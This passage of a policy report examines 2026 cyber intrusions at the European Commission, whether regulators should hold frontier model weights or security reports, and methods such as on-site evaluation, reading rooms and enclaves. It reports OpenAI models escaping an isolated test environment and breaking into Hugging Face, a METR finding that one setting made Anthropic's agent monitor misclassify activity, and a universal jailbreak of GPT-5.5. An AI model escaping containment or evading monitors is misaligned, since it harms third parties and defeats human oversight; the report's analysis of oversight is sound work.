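The March intrusion is the best documented of the three, because the EU institutions' cyber security service, CERT-EU (2026), published a detailed account. Hackers had tampered with Trivy, a tool that software developers use to scan for security flaws. The intrusion began when the Commission received a compromised version through its normal updates, much as American agencies had received the SolarWinds backdoor in 2020.

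The intruder obtained a secret key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts through Trivy on 19 March. The intruder searched for more keys the same day and attached a new one to an existing user's account to avoid notice. The Commission's security centre received alerts about unusual activity and heavy network traffic on 24 March, and staff secured the account the next day.

The Commission itself detected the intruder in about five days, far faster than the twenty months at the American bank regulator. But by then the intruder had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed files, or 340 gigabytes uncompressed.

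The account supported the Europa.eu websites. The stolen files related to sites run for up to 71 clients, of which 42 were parts of the Commission and at least 29 were other EU bodies. One stolen key could affect all of them because they shared a hosting service.

On 28 March a criminal group called ShinyHunters published the files and claimed that they included confidential documents and contracts. In its early analysis, CERT-EU confirmed only that they contained personal data, such as names and email addresses, but it was still examining the databases. It also found almost 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most were automatic notifications with little content, but some returned messages might include text written by members of the public.

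Publication increased the harm to the people in the files, but it let investigators see what the thief had taken without relying on logs.

The key also gave management rights over other Commission cloud accounts. CERT-EU had found no sign that the intruder used those rights, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bloomberg Government that internal systems were unaffected (*European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account*, 2026). If he is right, the separation between the public websites and the internal network worked.

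CERT-EU did not blame a state. The security company Aqua had attributed the Trivy compromise to a group called TeamPCP, and ShinyHunters is known for extortion. The evidence suggests that criminals were responsible, so this intrusion shows that the Commission's systems were vulnerable but provides little evidence about how interested foreign governments are.

### October: staff systems and the training platform

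The Commission detected a third intrusion on 22 October and confirmed four days later that it was a cyberattack. It did not announce the attack publicly until 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) quoted Regnier as saying the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. An EU official told Politico that the tool was ARTEX, the automated hacking program that the FBI had also warned about.

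The attack disrupted internal applications for around ten days, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. Staff lost access to Sysper, which handles salaries and leave, and had trouble with the system that reimburses medical expenses. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* adds that the translation services were briefly affected. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, so the attackers had not necessarily entered every application that stopped working.

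On 19 November, Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff. Four days later he confirmed that the attackers had obtained personal data from EU Academy, a platform where outsiders take courses on EU policy. *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the data consisted of names and email addresses. It belonged to the platform's users rather than to staff, so both statements can be true, but the second shows that the known damage could still grow a month after detection.

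The Commission warned users through a notice on the EU Academy website instead of emailing them. This was a poor way to reach them because, according to IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026), an earlier notice had already told them that the platform would be closed from 11 November until 14 January.

It is unclear whether the attackers had gone by then. When asked on 23 November whether the Commission had the attack fully under control, Regnier declined to draw any conclusion while the investigation continued (Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale*). The same day, Virkkunen and the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, warned staff to expect more interruptions while the Commission updated its systems.

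The Commission had not blamed anyone by 23 November, and Regnier said it would not do so until the investigators had finished. The website that carried The News International's *EU Commission shuts down EU Academy after cyberattack data leak* (2026) also listed a headline about a report that China-linked hackers were suspected. Such a report is not an official attribution, and the use of ARTEX does not show who was responsible, because both criminals and spies can get copies of it.

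No government or EU institution is known to have formally attributed any of the year's three intrusions to a state.

### What this means for the AI Office's files

There is no public evidence that any of the intruders reached an AI Office file. The reported statements by the Commission and CERT-EU mention neither the Office's files nor EU SEND. The January and March intruders could not have found answers to the August requests, because the AI Office had not yet sent those requests.

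The October attack is harder to dismiss because the AI Office probably had some answers by then, and the Commission had not published a complete list of the systems targeted. It had said only that they were "individual systems". It had not mentioned the AI Office, which is mildly reassuring, but the investigation was still under way.

The risk to the Office's files depends on what they share with the systems the attackers entered. If officials open EU SEND with the same accounts they use for the staff applications, for example, a stolen password might work on both. The breach of a training platform is little evidence that developers' reports are at risk if the AI Office keeps them on a separate system with its own accounts. The Commission has good reasons not to publish such details, but it could explain them privately to the developers whose reports it demands.

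Delay in warning developers may be a bigger problem. EU institutions must report a significant incident to CERT-EU within 24 hours of learning of it, but the July regulation sets no deadline for telling a developer that someone may have read its files. In October the Commission waited four weeks to tell the public about the attack, and another four days to confirm the leak to EU Academy's users.

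The Commission's spokesman defended saying little about the intrusions by arguing that attackers could exploit details of its countermeasures. This is a reasonable argument against telling the public everything, but it does not justify failing to tell a developer that its security report may have been stolen. The Commission could warn the company confidentially on the day it suspects a theft, without revealing how it is responding.

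## Whether these intrusions predict the security of frontier model information

The table compares the main cases. It counts an attribution as strong if a government has publicly blamed a state or its contractors, and weak if only unnamed officials have done so.

| Case | Way in | Dwell time | Who detected it | Data | Attribution | Classified systems reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce export bureau, 2006 | Flaws with no patch | Unknown | The department | Unknown | Weak (China) | None reported |
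| FDIC, 2010–2013 | Unknown | At least a year | The agency | Senior officials' computers, files unknown | Moderate (China) | None reported |
| Canada's research council, 2014 | Deceptive emails | Unknown | Canadian intelligence | Reportedly secrets, not specified | Strong (China) | None reported |
| OPM, 2012–2015 | A contractor's password (second intruder) | About 11 months from that login | Outsiders, then OPM | Personnel and clearance files | Moderate (China) | None reported |
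| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered update | About eight months | A security firm | Mostly email | Strong (Russia) | None reported |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Stolen signing key | Six weeks or more for some victims | State Department | Email | Fairly strong (China) | None reported |
| Bank regulator, 2023–2025 | Administrative account | About 20 months | Microsoft | Email containing banks' secrets | None | None reported |
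| Chemical plant files, 2024 | Remote-access device | Up to three days | CISA | Plants' security plans, no sign of copying | None | None reported |
| Three Energy Department laboratories, 2024 | Previously unknown flaws | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Strong (China-linked company) | None reported |
| Treasury, 2024 | Stolen remote-support key | Up to three months | The supplier | Sanctions and investment-review documents | Strong (China) | No |
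| Federal courts, 2025 | Reportedly, known flaws | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Sealed filings, extent unknown | Weak (Russia) | None reported |
| European Commission websites, March 2026 | Tampered security tool | About five days | The Commission | Website files and personal details | No state blamed | None reported |
| FinCEN, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None | None reported |

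"None reported" does not mean "no", because a government that lost classified files might well not disclose the loss. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect model weights lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The last column is a reason to prefer classified networks for the most sensitive material, but it does not show that those networks are safe.

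### An argument against giving regulators the information

These cases suggest a simple argument against entrusting regulators with frontier model information:

1. Foreign states can break into civilian agencies.
2. They would want what a regulator of frontier AI holds.
3. A regulator's copy adds materially to the risk of theft that already exists at the developer.
4. The added risk outweighs the benefit of oversight.

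The argument fails if any of these claims is false. Whether they are true depends partly on what the regulator holds.

### States can break into civilian agencies

In five of the cases in the table, the intrusion is confirmed and the evidence attributing it to a foreign state, or to hackers linked to one, is strong or fairly strong. These cases span ten years and two countries. The intruders used deceptive emails, a software update, forged logins, a support tool and flaws that nobody had yet patched. So an agency that had fixed the weakness behind one of these intrusions would still have been open to the others.

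A defender of regulators could reply that the table leaves out failed attacks. QTFY, the Chinese hacking group, failed to get into the Senate in 2026, and patching had kept it out of NASA. A new regulator could also avoid some of the older agencies' problems. It would have no files from the 1980s and could start with a complete list of its computers, which OPM lacked before its breach.

But successful attacks are missing from the public record too. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The evidence that states can enter civilian agencies is therefore very good, but it does not give a yearly probability of intrusion for any particular agency, especially one that does not exist yet.

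### They would want information about frontier models

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying the abilities of American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the method, distillation, as capturing a model's outputs and using them to train a different model. *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said the companies had used large networks of fraudulent accounts since at least late 2024. China called the allegations groundless. Two months later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

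This is good evidence of demand, but it can also suggest that regulators are less likely to be targets. Distillation needs only an account with the developer, so a Chinese company can learn a lot from a model without anyone breaking into a regulator. The accused are also companies rather than spies, and the agencies said only that the Chinese government was potentially aware of the activity, not that it ordered it.

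However, distilling a public model does not give a state the model's weights, the developer's source code or any unreleased model, all of which it might want. The agencies also urged developers to check customers' identities and look for coordinated extraction. If those measures work, stealing the original model becomes more attractive.

Nobody has publicly shown that any intruder in the table was looking for information about AI models, and most of the cases happened before regulators held such information. A foreign state would very probably want weights and training methods, and it would want a description of a developer's defences if it was already planning to break into that developer.

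### How well developers protect the originals

If a state can already steal a model from its developer, a second copy at a regulator adds less risk. The usual measure of developers' security is a scale that RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It defines each level by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system could probably stop |
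|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack anyone they can |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority the attacking state gives the target. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they rarely mount their most elaborate attacks, and they tailor each one to a single target. A frontier model could well be such a target.

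Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL1 requires more than one proof of identity at login. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers and monitors every copy. SL3 reduces the number of people who can work with the weights and requires them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it.

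In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. If both are right, developers have improved but still cannot expect to keep out a capable, determined state.

Anthropic's standard is consistent with that estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's list of attackers it aimed to stop, which included criminals, corporate spies and its own employees. The list also included state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not those that develop new methods for a particular target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by states.

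These estimates are not independent audits. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) collected the controls that developers describe in public, such as limits on outgoing data and rules that require several people to approve access. They filled some gaps with assumptions and found that outsiders could not check whether many of the controls worked. Security also varies between developers, so "roughly SL3" may be too high for some.

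Several incidents show how the developers' defences can fail:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
- In April 2026, the same article says, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. They could use the model, but there is no suggestion that they copied its weights.
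- In July 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped from what the company had called "a highly isolated environment" and broke into another company, Hugging Face, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach* reported. No foreign state was involved, but the isolation was weaker than OpenAI had believed.

None of these intrusions was a theft of model weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. In autumn 2026, Alper wrote for Reuters that few cases of stolen weights were known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights by a foreign state seems to have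 become public since.

The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a state with a stolen model would have every reason to use it quietly, and the developer might never find out. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry, government and other experts for *AI Security Priorities* and concluded that developers face threats from states that no single company can deal with alone. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, so they could profit if others accept this view. But their conclusion is consistent with Anthropic's decision to leave targeted state attacks outside its standard.

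RAND has not published a rating of a regulator to compare with these estimates, but some of the failures in the earlier cases were very basic by its standards. For example, OPM's neglect of two-factor login would have kept it below SL1. RAND expects an organisation at SL3 to have reached an advanced stage of zero trust, but in November 2026 most civilian agencies still did not fully meet the government's own zero-trust guidance. A developer's storage for weights is probably better protected than an ordinary agency network.

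The gap between a regulator's security and a developer's is smaller for documents than for weights. RAND's levels describe the protection of weights, and a developer may keep its security reports and research notes on a much less secure office network. RAND notes that a model's architecture, or basic structure, is harder to protect than its weights because many more employees need to know it. A regulator's copy of a research note might therefore be about as safe as the original, but its copy of the weights would probably be much less safe than the developer's.

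### What a second copy adds

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its model weights, including through less secure extra copies. Nobody knows how likely a state is to steal a model in a given year, so the percentages below are invented, only to show how the two risks combine.

Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing a copy from the regulator. The weights stay safe only if both organisations keep the state out, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. The total risk of theft is therefore 28 per cent. If the developer cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the chance that both keep the state out rises to 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2 per cent, and the total risk falls to 11.8 per cent.

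| Invented example | Risk without the regulator's copy | Risk with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly defended developer | 20% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Well-defended developer | 2% | 11.8% | 5.9 |

The regulator's copy raises the chance of theft by a similar amount in both cases, 8 percentage points in the first and 9.8 in the second. But for the well-defended developer, this makes theft almost six times as likely and removes most of the benefit of its expensive security. The copy therefore matters most once developers are well defended. If developers are still at about SL3, it may matter less today than in a few years, when a regulator used to holding weights might find it hard to stop.

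The calculation assumes that the two risks are independent, which they are not if the developer and the regulator share a supplier. Suppose both use the same cloud company, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a failure there that exposes both copies. If the developer's overall risk is still 20 per cent and the regulator's still 10 per cent, the total is about 24 per cent instead of 28, because more of the regulator's risk falls in years when the state would have got the model from the developer anyway.

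When both copies depend on the same supplier, the second adds less risk, but neither copy is safer. This overlap in risk disappears if the developer keeps its weights on an isolated system that a failure at the supplier cannot expose.

A state that fails to get into the developer may also put more effort into the regulator, so the regulator's risk could rise above 10 per cent as the developer's falls. Keeping the weights for only a month would give intruders less time to steal them, but an intruder already inside the regulator could copy them as soon as they arrived. The intruder at the bank regulator had access for twenty months.

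The added risk is much smaller if the regulator holds a description of the developer's defences but no weights. Suppose that reading the description raises a thief's chance of stealing the well-defended developer's weights from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a state steals the description, the overall risk to the weights is 0.9 × 2 per cent plus 0.1 × 10 per cent, or 2.8 per cent. That increase of 0.8 percentage points is less than a tenth of the increase from storing a copy of the weights.

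The claim that a regulator's copy adds materially to the risk is therefore convincing for weights but much less so for reports. The percentages could be wrong by a lot, but the difference would remain, because a thief who steals a report still has to break into the developer to get the weights.

### Why size protects weights but not reports

RAND expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice or prevent. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours.

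If a regulator held 3,000 documents averaging one megabyte each, an intruder could copy them all over the same connection in four minutes.

A developer can use this difference by installing hardware that limits how fast data leaves the weight storage. At one megabit a second, copying the model would take about 93 days. Most customers and employees would hardly notice the limit, because they need the model's text answers, which are small, rather than its weights. A regulator cannot protect a report this way, because officials need to read the report itself, and even at that speed a thief could copy a one-megabyte report in eight seconds.

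An agency can still set an alert for any account that opens hundreds of documents in an hour. That would help against an intruder who copied everything, but not against one who knew which developer to target and opened a single file.

Size is becoming a weaker protection for weights too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that a thief could shrink a model more than sixteenfold with little loss of quality, because the compressed version does not need to run efficiently. A sixteenfold reduction would cut the 22 hours to about an hour and 25 minutes, or closer to three hours if the reduction starts from weights stored at two bytes each. Strict limits remain useful, because copying the one-terabyte model under the one-megabit limit would still take nearly six days after compression.

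Slowing the theft of model weights helps only if someone is monitoring for it. The compressed model in this example would be about 63 gigabytes. In March 2026 an intruder copied 92 gigabytes of compressed files from one of the European Commission's cloud accounts before staff secured it. A regulator that stored weights in a similar account could lose them the same way, even though the transfer would be large enough to notice.

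The compression study also considers three defences that change the weights. A developer could make the weights harder to compress, keep changing them so that the pieces a thief collects over time do not fit together, or add a hidden watermark. A watermark would not prevent theft, but if the regulator's copy had its own mark, investigators who found a stolen model might be able to tell which organisation had lost it. That would give the regulator a stronger reason to protect its copy.

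None of these defences protects a secret small enough to remember. RAND notes that an engineer could memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. An official could do the same with a training method after reading a good description of it.

### Whether the added risk outweighs the benefit

Oversight can also make theft less likely. A regulator that reads a developer's security report may find a weakness and make the company fix it. In the example of the poorly defended developer, the regulator's copy of the weights raised the total risk of theft from 20 to 28 per cent. If the regulator's work also cut the developer's own risk to about 11 per cent, the total would return to 20, and any further improvement would leave the weights safer than they would be without a regulator.

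For the well-defended developer, no improvement in its own security could make up for the regulator's copy, because the copy alone carries a 10 per cent risk. If the regulator holds only a security report, oversight would have to cut the developer's own risk from 2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent to break even. That might be achievable, since a single overlooked weakness could account for much of the risk.

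Oversight is meant to inform governments about security incidents as well as prevent theft. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Greg Casar called for independent safety tests and disclosure of security incidents to be mandatory, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face had suspected that a leading AI company was behind the attack, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. A government that relies on such announcements learns of an incident when the company is ready to admit it, and may not learn of incidents the company fails to notice.

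Some people who worry about theft also want information to be shared. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second among their priorities for AI security, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states. Developers would gain from such systems because governments have classified intelligence about attackers that the companies lack.

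Regulators have no common unit for comparing the harm of a stolen model with the harm of a dangerous failure they might have caught, so they must judge separately whether to hold each kind of information. The argument against holding model weights is strong. A theft would be irreversible, the regulator's network would probably be less secure than the developer's storage, and officials can test a model without keeping a copy. To justify taking a copy, a regulator would need to identify a test that evaluators could not run at the developer.

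Whether giving a regulator descriptions of defences raises or lowers the overall risk depends on what the regulator does with them. It could easily lower the risk if it has experts who find weaknesses, check the repairs and then delete the details, but if it only files the reports, it would have all the risk and almost none of the benefit. The same applies to detailed records of dangerous-capability tests, except that these would mainly help a thief misuse the model rather than steal it.

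The argument fails for short incident reports and summaries of test results. A government can learn from them that something has gone wrong without learning how to repeat it, and stealing them would usually do limited harm. A developer that refused to provide even these because of OPM or SolarWinds would be drawing far too broad a lesson from those cases.

Congress faces the same problem when it asks for information. In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. Alper reported that he also asked how the companies defended themselves. Complete answers would help show whether developers are at SL3 and how often states try to break in. They would also put descriptions of five developers' defences in one congressional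 office, so Khanna would need secure storage before the companies replied.

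## Ways for a regulator to examine a model without holding it

After hackers read the bank regulator's email, some large banks stopped sending it files electronically, but its examiners could still read what they needed on site. A regulator of frontier AI could start by examining models at the company's site, instead of switching to that after a breach.

A regulator could examine a model in five main ways, from sending it questions to keeping a copy of its weights. All of them leave the regulator with something worth stealing, even if it is only a one-page conclusion. Three earlier intrusions can be used to test how much each method leaves to steal: the 2024 breach of Treasury computers with a stolen support key, the exposure of the bank regulator's mailboxes through a compromised account, and the tampered SolarWinds update of 2020.

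### Questions sent through the developer's interface

In the lightest arrangement, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer gives an evaluator a credential for an API, usually a secret key. The evaluator sends questions over the internet, the servers return the model's answers, and the evaluator scores them. The regulator still ends up with the questions, the answers, its notes and the credential.

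Most outside evaluators currently work through an interface of this kind, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Government institutes also test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers use these models to learn what a model could do if someone got round its safeguards. But this makes an evaluator's credential more valuable than a customer's, since a thief could use it to query an unreleased model that refuses very little.

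Testers using an interface can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they cannot easily show that it is unable to, because they may have missed the question that would have drawn out the answer. They often have little time to look for it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can improve the tests by revealing more, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, but an evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's credential, could use those probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture.

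Testers may also be unable to confirm that they examined the version the public will use. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way round the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

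### Evaluators inside the company

A regulator can keep access credentials off its own network by sending evaluators to the developer. The company gives them a desk, a laptop and an account on its internal systems. They run their tests there and take away only a report, which the company first checks for secrets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this is safer than giving remote evaluators deep access, because an intruder in a remote evaluator's network might be able to copy the weights or remove safety controls.

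Evaluators on the premises can also examine how a company uses and guards its models, which they cannot learn from the models' answers. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, and the activity was then much less likely to be monitored. This flaw would have been very hard to find without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

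Anthropic and OpenAI promised larger arrangements that September. By mid-October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The six could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these agreements but argued they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

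Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room at the bank and can read the relevant systems but not change them. The comparison describes the access well, but bank inspectors have legal powers, while METR is there by agreement. A regulator's inspectors would be closer to bank inspectors in this respect.

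A spy service could still recruit an evaluator who works on site, and that evaluator may learn more than many of the developer's employees know. A regulator based in Brussels would also have to keep staff in California to examine models on site continuously.

### Documents that stay with the developer

To read a security plan, a regulator needs less access than METR has. The developer can put the plan in a reading room or in an online repository that it runs. An official reads the plan there, asks questions and writes down a conclusion. The developer can prevent copying and record which pages the official opened.

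Companies preparing to merge already have their advisers read competitively sensitive documents in "clean rooms", isolated physical or digital spaces that log access and do not let material out. AI developers have also shown confidential documents to outsiders. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an earlier review in which the reviewers had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a risk report.

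A room on the company's premises is much safer than an online repository. If officials can open the repository from their desks, hackers who control their computers can read whatever they read. Officials who visit the room would expose only the notes they took away, and the company could keep even those in a safe for their next visit.

The official cannot tell from reading a plan whether the developer follows it. To check, the official could choose a few of the plan's claims, such as that two people must approve any copy of the weights, and ask to see the records of recent approvals. This would still be much less work than a full inspection.

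### Tests on a classified network

Some questions a regulator might ask a model are secret. A government expert's questions about nuclear weapons, for example, may reveal what the government knows, so neither the questions nor the expert's view of the answers can go to an ordinary AI company. The model can instead run inside a classified system, where officials with security clearances question it and keep the records.

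The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American nuclear weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of tests, the agency gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, written so that staff without clearances could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter. In a preliminary test, the filter caught about 95 per cent of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. The company wrote the test questions with an AI system and the agency checked the answers, so neither had to show the other its real data.

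The agency could judge whether Claude's answers would help someone build a weapon, which Anthropic could not do alone. But a classified test reveals little about how a company behaves, and outsiders cannot check the results. If the test runs on a network cut off from the internet, that network must contain a copy of the weights, which someone has to guard even if the regulator does not control it.

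Classified testing is also slow, and it excludes anyone without a clearance, including most academic experts. Using it for every test would be a poor choice if a model is due for release next week. Regulators can reduce both problems by using the classified network only for questions that are secret and letting outside experts test everything else.

### A copy of the weights

Full custody lets a regulator alter a model, run it without the developer watching, and test it again years later. It is the only arrangement that still works if the developer goes out of business or refuses to cooperate.

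The best precedent comes from weapons research rather than regulation. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards took the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox report quoted by van der Weij. Staff installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer shared by researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories. By late August it was running on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

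Carrying the weights by hand kept them off the internet during the move, and a classified network protects them better than an office network. But few regulators have guards like a weapons laboratory's, and a breach in July 2025 affected some of the nuclear weapons agency's office systems. A copy also becomes less useful if the developer replaces the model, which may happen within months. The regulator would then need another delivery or be left guarding an old model whose theft could still do harm.

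### What an intruder would still get

The table gives a judgement of what hackers could obtain by breaking into the regulator. It assumes that the regulator keeps its reports, and in the last row also the weights, on an ordinary office network.

| Arrangement | Stolen support key | Compromised mailbox | Tampered software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Questions, answers, notes and a working credential | Results, and any credential sent by email | Questions, answers, notes and credentials, perhaps for months |
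| Evaluators on site | The final report | Drafts, appointments and evaluators' names | The final report |
| Reading room at the developer | Notes that officials took away | Questions and notes sent by email | Notes that officials took away |
| Classified network | Unclassified summaries | Unclassified summaries and testers' names | Unclassified summaries; test records only if a backdoor could send them out |
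| Custody of weights | The weights | Details of where and how the regulator stores them | The weights |

The credential is the interface's worst weakness and the easiest to fix. Charnock and Williams note that leaked keys can stay valid for months, as the one used against the Treasury may have. If the developer sets an evaluator's account to expire at the end of a two-week test, a stolen credential stops working then even if nobody has noticed the theft. The developer can also require a physical security device for each login, although hackers who control the evaluator's computer might still use an open session.

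If a regulator kept its results out of email, a spy service that broke into a mailbox would learn much less. But appointments and names are harder to hide, and the service could use them to work out which developer the regulator was examining and whom to approach.

A tampered software update is harder to contain because the developer might install it too. Hackers could then reach the documents in the developer's reading room, and perhaps the evaluators' laptops, even if the regulator held very little.

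### Whether the developer can influence the test

A company that hosts a test can watch it. If it sees the questions, it could train its next model to answer them safely without making the model safer on other questions. It could also give evaluators an unusually well-behaved version. Employees might speak less freely to evaluators with a manager in the room. In October 2026, the companies were discussing having their employees observe embedded evaluators at work because they worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

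Publication terms can also affect what outsiders learn. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. At Anthropic, METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. These protections are useful, but the companies still choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, already had a business partnership with the company.

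A regulator with legal powers could solve much of this by choosing its own inspectors, arriving unannounced and deciding for itself what to publish, but it would still need a way to hide its questions from the developer.

A regulator could examine a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the software organisation OpenMined, describes how two evaluators, one of them Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside enclaves. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's answers. This was progress on an earlier trial with staff from Anthropic and Britain's institute, which used an open-source model as a stand-in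 for a company's own.

It is too early to rely on enclaves for everything. The Gemini test ran on machines in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware to keep Google out. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked this kind of protection as the fourth most important priority for AI security, which suggests they thought much work remained. The answers also go back to the evaluator, so an enclave does not protect them from someone who has broken into the regulator.

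The European Commission can require a developer to switch off its logs. This would keep the developer from seeing the regulator's test, but it would also keep it from seeing a thief. A narrower solution would be to record who connected, from where and how much data they received, but not what they asked. The developer could then spot a strange login without reading the test.

### Deleting evidence and proving a case

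A regulator that deletes a file to protect it from hackers can no longer show it to a court. This conflict is particularly clear in the EU, where the European Commission must delete developers' data once it no longer needs them. It may have to show an accused developer its evidence years later, and an official's memory of a deleted security plan would not be enough.

Keeping everything also carries legal risks. In their discussion of evaluators' records, Charnock and colleagues note that an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its systems. A regulator's or evaluator's notes on a developer's weaknesses might similarly end up with opposing lawyers in a lawsuit, who would need to protect them too.

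To reduce the conflict, the developer can keep the document and the regulator can keep its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct a security plan from the code. If the regulator later brings a case, it can demand the original and check it against the code to confirm that the developer has not altered it.

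A fingerprint cannot replace a document that the developer has destroyed, so the law would have to require developers to keep the originals and punish any loss severely enough that destroying one was never worthwhile. It could also let a court assume that the missing document supported the regulator's case. If the regulator seriously suspected that a developer would destroy evidence anyway, it would do better to take a copy and store it on a stand-alone computer.

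### A worked example

Suppose a regulator needs to know whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks, and whether its developer's plan for protecting the weights is good enough. The regulator builds 20 practice networks and decides in advance to count the model as dangerous if it breaks into five or more.

Two evaluators take the practice networks to the developer on an encrypted drive and run the test on its machines. The model breaks into seven of the networks. The evaluators write down the score, compute a hash of the full test records and leave the records with the developer. The account the developer gave them expires that evening. The developer may have seen the practice networks, so the regulator will need new ones next time.

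Another official reads the security plan in a room at the company, checks some of its claims against the developer's records and finds it adequate. She calculates the plan's fingerprint and leaves her notes in the company's safe. The regulator then has to keep only four small files:

| File | Contents | What a thief would learn |
|---|---|---|
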